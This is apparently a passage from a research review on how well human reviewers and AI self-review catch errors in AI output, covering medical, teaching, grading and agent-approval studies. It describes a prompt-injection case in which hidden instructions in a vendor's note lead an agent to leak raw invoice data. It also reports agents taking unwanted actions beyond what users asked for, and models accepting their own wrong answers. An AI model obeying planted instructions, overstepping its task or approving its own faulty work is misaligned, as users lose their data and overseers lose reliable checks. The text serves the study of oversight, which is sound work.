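In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both the errors reviewers caught and their false alarms. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

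The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, excluding those that an expert could not have verified from the video or where the experts' own consensus was unclear. The instructions warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not mention planted errors.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They were somewhat better at noticing excessive praise (51%) than excessive criticism (40%).

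The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases with a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. The experts had already recorded their own judgement, so one who saw that EduPanel was wrong had good reason to keep that judgement. A team that counted only revised scores would therefore overlook many of the errors that experts caught.

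### Automation bias

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians missed so much partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in medical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as a physician does by sending the stomach-bug reply. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour the software did not mark.

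Limited attention may explain why reviewers miss errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) on automated support in aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt it without independent verification, and explained both by how people allocate attention. It is sensible to check a source less closely when it is usually right, but this makes its errors easier to miss. Biro and colleagues similarly suspect that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers may check a more reliable model's work less carefully.

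In an early experiment on modern AI advice, radiologists were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was correct. Sánchez describes the 2023 study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of the radiologists' ratings were too. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. The experiment compared correct advice with wrong advice, so it didn't measure how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

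In a smaller study that does include that comparison, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. Missing these cancers is an error of omission, and the drop in sensitivity is the clearest sign in these experiments that an AI can make a reviewer perform worse than working without it. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, because there were few readers and the researchers had deliberately included many cases with AI errors.

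An algorithm's output can also influence people's decisions without making them more accurate. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not improve accuracy and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in decisions, because participants anchored on it. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI output, but awareness may not be enough, since Dong's experts had received a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

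Reviewers may miss a model's errors because of automation bias, because the errors are hard to see, or because people defer to any suggestion, whoever makes it. A low catch rate alone does not show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare catch rates for the same errors with and without a machine.

### The same wrong advice from a person

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made such a comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to either a human colleague or an AI. They also varied the number of correct answers, so that the 5 was either too harsh (four correct, for a fair grade of 8) or too lenient (one correct, for a fair grade of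 2).

Each teacher then gave their own grade. The main measure, the fairness gap, is the absolute difference between that grade and the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

When the grade was too harsh, the gap averaged 1.39 points under the colleague's label and 1.59 under the AI's, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, based on a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and location. The regression estimated the effect at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the grade was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points under the colleague's label and 1.8 under the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. But the interval for that comparison runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the AI label could have had as large an effect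 on lenient grades as on harsh ones.

The researchers' explanation is that strictness looks like competence. A teacher who sees a strict AI as able and accountable lets the low grade stand, but a generous grade from an AI invites doubt. In the harsh case, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. (These figures come from separate calculations and overlap.)

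This explanation is plausible but not well established. The teachers answered the questions about the grader after they chose a grade, so they may have been justifying a decision already made. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, although the difference was smaller for harsh grades. That fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

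The wrong grade seems to have influenced teachers more than the label saying where it came from. Even when a harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place, even though they had the list of correct answers in front of them. Some may have thought that four correct answers out of five deserved less than an 8, although the AI label's effect persisted when the researchers moved the fair grade by a point in either direction. Sánchez describes a related experiment in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. So at least part of what looks like automation bias is probably deference to advice in general.

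### Planted errors in human-written papers

Reviewers also miss most planted errors when no AI is involved. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to each of 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, after inserting nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a catch rate of 29% to 33%. Training between the papers made little difference. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another test, in which 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

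These catch rates are close to that of Biro's physicians, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Errors in a study's design may be harder to spot than a misspelled medication, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. In Schroter's trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified its biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject it. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, so a gate can work even if its reviewers miss most of the errors. The missed errors become a problem when the author fixes only what the reviewers listed and resubmits.

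Dong and colleagues found a similar failure in the round where experts worked without AI. A biology video placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before cell division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the error. AI reviewers can also do fairly well at catching errors planted in papers. The best system Litvak (2026) tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* caught 71 of 100.

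| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors in the material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | 4 of 7 scored values | Caught 82% of wrong digits, about 77% of values from the wrong cell, 31% of broken rules |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafted messages | Caught about 33% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts with teaching experience | 26 of 106 AI scores analysed | Caught 44%, with 10% false alarms |
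| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | Rated 20% to 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Every suggested grade, by 3 points | Average remaining error with harsh grades: 1.6 points under the AI label, 1.4 under the human label; with lenient grades: 1.8 and 1.9 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 peer reviewers | 9 major errors per human-written paper | Caught 29% to 33% |

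### How far the results apply to practice

In three of these experiments (Beck's, Goulas's and Dratsch's), the researchers produced the supposed AI advice themselves. This let them control the errors, but an invented mistake may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes. Beck's team reduced this problem by modelling their errors on ones that language models had made. In Goulas's experiment, a panel of experts designed the scenarios around plausible human grading mistakes, and the researchers then checked that these resembled the mistakes ChatGPT-4o makes. Goulas's task was also unusually easy, because a teacher could work out the fair grade from the list. The experiment tests whether teachers will overrule a grade they can see is wrong, and is weaker evidence of whether they could find an error without such help.

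The share of wrong items was also high: 22% in Biro's experiment, 57% in Beck's and 100% in Goulas's, where each teacher saw a single wrong grade. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's 12 errors in 40 cases far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors might keep reviewers alert, so catch rates in practice could be lower than those in the table. Beck's participants did not become noticeably more vigilant after three wrong values in a row. But reviewing all ten tables took them about nine minutes on average, so the experiment can't show how vigilant a reviewer stays over months of mostly correct output.

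The reviewers had little at stake. Goulas's teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, and no patient depended on what Dratsch's radiologists or Biro's physicians decided. Professionals might take more care with a real case, or less if they have a long queue. Beck's study is one of the few that tested incentives directly, but its bonus of £0.75 for the top tenth of participants is a weak incentive.

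Staff in real workplaces can also ignore the AI's draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. If they tended to discard the faulty drafts, fewer errors would reach patients than Biro's results suggest, but the usage rate doesn't show which drafts they discarded.

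Some of the experiments used very few errors. Biro's result comes from four faulty messages, and a different four could have given a quite different catch rate. Testing more physicians would have given a more precise estimate for those four messages, but it would not have shown how often physicians catch other errors.

### Evidence that review helped

Biro's physicians still stopped about a third of the planted errors, all of which would have got through without review. Some reviewers do much better. According to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who review notes of their own consultations have an advantage because they may remember what was said, but they are less likely to notice what the software left out, since nothing on the page looks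 wrong.

Clinicians make useful corrections in ordinary work too. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they frequently revise names, medication doses and test details, any of which can change a note's clinical meaning. But a record of edits, like an approval rate, doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, is the largest in this area. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by radiologists with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Automation bias evidently did not cancel the benefit of this system. But the trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

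A person working with a model does not always do better than the model alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test a gate, since the physicians could consult the model as they liked, but it shows that besides missing errors, people can fail to use correct output.

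Measuring the net effect of a gate requires comparing the same AI output before and after review. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) did this at a hospital in Seoul in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An AI drafted discharge notes for 50 past emergency cases, and six physicians each edited all 50 drafts, taking a median of 32 seconds per note. Three other emergency physicians then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which were raw drafts, edited drafts or notes the six had written without AI.

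The raw drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones for completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). The edited notes were more concise (4.23 against 3.98), and the two were about equally useful. These differences are small, and the raters agreed only weakly about correctness, but on these measures the physicians' editing improved little except concision. Both the raw and edited drafts scored higher than the notes written without AI on completeness, correctness and usefulness.

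But average ratings can hide a rare, serious error. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in.

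## What raises or lowers a human reviewer's catch rate

The same reviewer can catch most errors in one setting and few in another, depending partly on how rare the errors are, what the screen shows, when the reviewer has to decide, and whether the reviewer thinks about the work before seeing the AI's answer. A remedy for any of these may help reviewers tell wrong work from correct work, or it may only make them flag more of both.

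### Rare errors

Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, among distractors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

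Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from distractors hardly changed (a difference of 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Radiologists and airport security officers were not reliably less affected than novices. The figure of 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

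A change of threshold alone can greatly lower the catch rate, even if the reviewer is as perceptive as before. For example, consider the reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If rare errors make this reviewer so reluctant to flag anything that the false-alarm rate drops to 2%, the catch rate falls to about 30%.

This suggests that people will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues on these grounds that highly accurate output can take more effort to verify. That may be true of the effort per error found, but it doesn't mean that more errors escape. At Wolfe's rates, reviewers miss 35 targets in 1,000 searches that contain 500, but only 3 in 1,000 searches that contain 10. The number they catch falls from 465 to 7. The number of missed errors can still grow if the volume of work does. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*,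 a review agency halves its error rate while applications triple, and harmful approvals rise by half.

The effect may be weaker for people who review AI output than it was in the laboratory, because they seldom learn whether an output they approved was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned the right answer after every search, probably because each confirmation that nothing was there strengthened the expectation that nothing would be. In some of the studies they discuss, the threshold barely moved without such feedback.

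Two experiments varied the error rate of AI output, but neither measured how many errors people catch. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram tasks, and found that people relied on it less when they saw more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing companies' financial figures. The reviewer looked up more of the figures when the researchers stated a higher error rate. People might do the same, but the experiment didn't include any.

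### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers can't catch an error if the evidence for it isn't on the screen. Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

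In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens for such cases on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
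| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quotes the user's instruction. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

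Reviewers refused more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones, so part of the improvement came from greater suspicion. But d′, which measures how well reviewers tell the two apart, also rose from about 1.3 on the first screen to 1.8 on the last. Most of that increase came from adding information. The final step, which only rearranged the information, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The rearranged screen was no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps (7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each).

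The trade-off between catches and false alarms would change at a gate where few requests are unsafe. If 5% of 1,000 requests were unsafe and these rates still held, the last screen would catch about 15 more of them than the first, but it would also raise about 55 more false alarms and add nearly five hours of reviewing time. The rates might not hold, because people get used to approving when almost everything is fine. Hossain and colleagues leave this question to later studies. The screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, this software detected 107 of 120 violations, and any violation it misses would not appear in the statement above the buttons.

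A clearer display does not always help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The speed is useful, but the extra confidence could do harm if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

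#### Explanations from the model

A reviewer can ask the model to explain its answer in order to check its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

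Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 above those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct a model's errors, but their figures give little support for this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with a bare diagnosis (depending on whether its brief explanation was also wrong).

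The gain seems to have come instead from radiologists being somewhat more likely to accept correct diagnoses when they read the reasoning, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason step by step (in 80% of cases, compared with 75%). The reasoning format still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's answers were correct. But the researchers found no significant effect in the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

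The list of five diagnoses did worse. When the first diagnosis on it was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything that isn't on it. These percentages rest on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format, and the wrong cases differed between formats. Even so, showing reviewers several alternatives may encourage them to consider other answers less than it appears to.

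### When the reviewer decides

A user can approve or reject an agent's action when the agent asks, or set a rule beforehand. A rule made in a calm moment ought to protect people from their own hurried approvals. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, using the simulated day of agent actions described earlier and 113 participants from outside the software industry. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget, went beyond what the user had asked for.

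One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the user. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 54% for those with the AI filter and 40% for those with their own rules. After adjustment, the rate for the group with rules was 20 percentage points lower than for the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It was also about 15 points lower than for the AI-filter group, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

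Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. The other 26 rules settled it in advance. The agent carried out 148 unwanted actions in this group. Users approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and an "allow" rule let the other 15 through.

Participants could most easily have done better on private information. None of the day's tasks required the agent to read any, so a "never" rule would have blocked both unwanted readings without interfering with the tasks. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests. If those 23 had all chosen "never", the agent would have carried out 116 unwanted actions instead of 148. They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that no task would need private information, and keeping the choice open was reasonable, but it meant they made the decision when they were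 most likely to say yes.

When the agent asked for approval, participants with rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The experiment can't show why, because participants with rules saw requests only in the categories they had set to "ask". They may have felt that writing rules had already protected them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how many unwanted actions a gate stops.

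Some approvals may not have been mistakes from the user's point of view. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But participants had also said before the task which kinds of action they would never allow, and they still approved 24 of the 56 unwanted actions of those kinds that the agent requested.

The AI filter also provides a small, unintended test of whether rarity affects the catch rate. It removed most of the harmless requests, so 70% of those that reached the user were unwanted, compared with 39% in the group that decided on everything. Under the low-prevalence effect, people should catch more unwanted actions when such actions are more common, but people with the filter approved a slightly higher share of them (46% against 40%). The difference could be chance, and ten requests are too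 few for people to form an expectation of how common unwanted ones are. But fewer interruptions did not by themselves make people more careful with the requests that remained.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If a suggestion influences people as soon as they see it, they might do better to form a view first. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing the computer's marks together with a mammogram and showing them only after participants had searched the image. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, so the improvement doesn't appear to come simply from flagging more. In a separate experiment, participants could choose whether to call up the marks, and few did, so an organisation that wants people to take an extra step probably has to build it into the process.

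Showing the AI's answer late may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when shown before they formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. This loss may be acceptable at a validation gate, since the reviewer's purpose is to find errors.

The larger drawback of judging first is the time it takes. A reviewer can form an independent view of a grade or a scan in a few minutes, but doing the same for a 30-page brief would mean writing much of the brief. Judging first also doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. Dong's experts had all scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, and they still missed more than half of the planted errors.

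Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other forms include a compulsory delay or a required explanation. Yan cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Making people slow down does not necessarily make them search better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to stop people missing more targets when targets are rare. People searched no more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which parts of an image they had not looked at, and a compulsory delay before responding did not eliminate the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs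 of searchers. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right raised the catch rate, and these also raised false alarms.

Forcing steps also try reviewers' patience. In Hossain's experiment, the approval screens with the most information roughly doubled the time per decision, and volunteers rated them as much more demanding (about 43 on a standard workload scale, compared with 27 for the plainest screen). That effort is bearable for twelve decisions, but the developers who had grown careless about permission requests faced hundreds. Beck's participants flagged fewer values when flagging required them to type a correction, so a team that adds work only to refusals should expect fewer refusals.

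### Planted errors as a continuing test

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's catch rate and may also raise it. Airports use them for both purposes. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that did not. The performance data are classified, so it is hard for outsiders to study which settings work best.

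In their own experiments, Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter among similar letters. In the first, 25 of 250 ordinary searches contained the target, and they mixed in another 50 searches with planted targets. This raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%, and students caught more of the ordinary targets. In the last experiment, students caught 74.4% of ordinary targets with planting and 68.7% without, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Telling students about each planted target improved their results somewhat, but planting helped even without that feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

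When people had to look for two different letters and the researchers planted only one, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, planting wrong digits would help them find wrong digits but might not help them find figures that break a reporting rule. A team would therefore have to update its planted errors whenever it changed the model.

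Planting can also just make people more suspicious. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells, on a platform where contestants label medical images for prizes. A third of the images were test items, on which people got feedback after answering, and 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

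This result can be reconciled with Becker's because hardly anyone in Becker's experiments mistook an L for a T, so a lower threshold could add few false alarms. Blood cells are hard to tell apart, and most AI output that needs a human reviewer is probably more like them. False feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed also led to more false alarms, though people missed fewer cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Using such feedback would also require an employer to lie to its reviewers.

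Test items were more useful in Epping's experiment when the researchers used them to correct the reviewers' answers. Some participants used a slider, instead of a yes-or-no answer, to show how likely a cell was to be cancerous. The researchers compared the answers on the test items with the truth and adjusted the rest accordingly, first for each person and then for the average of nine people. With 20% cancerous test items, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while the adjusted averages missed about 9% and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Adjusting the group's average was essential, because adjusting each person's answers separately raised individual miss rates to about 60%. Most teams can't assign nine reviewers to each item, but asking reviewers for a degree of confidence takes little extra effort and lets a team set the threshold itself.

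Planting errors on Becker's scale would add more than a quarter to the reviewers' work, because a team would have to add about 267 wrong outputs to a batch of 1,000 to raise the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 25%. The same effort might do as much good elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Far fewer planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate, but probably not to change what reviewers expect.

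In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, track whether reviewers find them, and share the results anonymously with the team. This is advice rather than a tested programme, but the research on feedback supports one part of it, telling reviewers about the errors they missed. Confirming every correct approval could lower their catch rate by reminding them how rarely anything is wrong.

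### Short training in AI literacy

Teaching people how models work and where they fail is cheaper than any of these measures, but it may not change people's behavior. Puppart and Aru tested a short training in AI literacy and found no fall in over-reliance, which suggests that it does not raise the catch rate. Training the BMJ's peer reviewers to deal with errors in research papers also made little difference.

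A reviewer with this general knowledge knows that some outputs are wrong, but not which ones. Practice with examples of a model's actual mistakes might work better, since Becker's participants improved at finding the targets the researchers had planted. It would probably have the same limitation and leave reviewers no better at noticing kinds of error they had never practised on.

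## When the producer approves its own output

Human review is slow, so many teams ask the model that produced the work to check it. This self-review becomes self-approval when the model's verdict is enough for the output to be accepted. A coding agent that rereads its change and fixes a mistake has reviewed its own work. If the software then merges the change because the agent reported it as correct, the agent has approved its own work.

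In the closest form of self-approval, a model checks its output in the same conversation, where it can still see its earlier reasoning. The same model can also review the output in a new conversation that contains nothing else. A second agent can do the review after reading the first agent's reasoning, so it starts with an explanation of why the work is right. In the most distant form, the person who commissioned the output approves it. That person didn't write it, but did decide what the model should do and usually wants the job finished.

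Auditors call a similar problem a self-review threat. The international code of ethics for accountants defines this as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement, made by them or a colleague in the firm, when their current work relies on it. For example, a firm might value a client's property and later audit the accounts that contain the valuation. The code treats this separately from the threat of self-interest, since an honest accountant with nothing to gain can still fail to question an old assumption. The distinction is useful for AI because a model with no financial interest in its output can still repeat its mistakes when reviewing it.

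### The argument against self-approval

If an error comes from a false belief, such as a misreading of the brief, and the producer still has that belief when it reviews the output, it should be more likely than an outsider to miss the error. (For a model, "false belief" here means only a tendency to repeat the same wrong answer.) This argument doesn't apply to slips such as a mistyped digit, which a producer may spot as easily as anyone.

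Misread briefs seem to be common in AI-written code. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in several stages, and judged every stage with tests the agents couldn't see. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound work, wrote tests for every requirement and passed them all, yet failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation another 24%. The specifications were rarely at fault. In a sample of 60 such stages, the written specifications stated or implied the correct behaviour in 46, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. Some of the wrong logic may have been slips, so false beliefs could account for well under 54% of the failures.

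### Whether the same error comes back

The other premise is that the false belief survives until the review. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. They took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again in a new conversation, without seeing its first answer. Only 8% of the new answers were correct. About 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and the rest were wrong in some other way or unclear. The questions were hard for these models, which answered about 41% correctly, so a stronger model would probably recover more often.

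Self-review may be less reliable when it happens in the same conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes work by Tsui on 14 open models. The models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it appeared as someone else's text. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

Song also ran an experiment on fresh starts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted 150 errors in them and had the same model review them in four ways.

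| How the model reviewed its work | Planted errors caught | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, first look | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, second look | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New conversation, output only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New conversation, output and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |

On a score that combines the two columns, reviewing the output alone in a new conversation was reliably better than a second review in the original conversation, but not reliably better than a first review there. Across all runs, the advantage over a first review is statistically significant only if the analysis includes a run whose records Song could not verify. The experiment therefore gives a good reason not to repeat a review in the same conversation, but only a weak reason to prefer a new conversation for a single review. It may also make self-review in general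 look more effective than it is, because Song added the errors after the model had finished, so they did not come from the model's own false beliefs.

There is less evidence on what happens when a second agent reads the first one's reasoning. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) mentions a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. We would expect this if reading an agent's reasoning passes on its false beliefs, but one pilot can't establish that it does.

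### Wrong answers on medical images

An outside reviewer might accept the same wrong answers as the producer, so a producer that repeats its errors is not necessarily the worse reviewer. Jin and colleagues tested this by comparing the two directly.

When each of the six models judged its own answers, it accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average, a catch rate of 29%. The researchers then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, in new conversations and without being told which model had written them. This produced more than 122,000 judgements. Their statistical analysis controlled for two simpler explanations, that some models accept more answers overall and that some models' errors are more convincing to every judge.

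After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. For example, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and about 93% at 8.5.

This could still be a general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. Such a preference would cause extra misses, but it would also prevent some false alarms. To separate it from a specific weakness for its own errors, Jin and colleagues assembled 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and had all six models judge each one. They then calculated

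(own wrong answers accepted − others' wrong answers accepted) − (own correct answers accepted − others' correct answers accepted),

with each term as a percentage. A model that favoured all its own answers equally would score zero. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than those of other models, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often. The difference is 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), so the preference was stronger when the answer was wrong.

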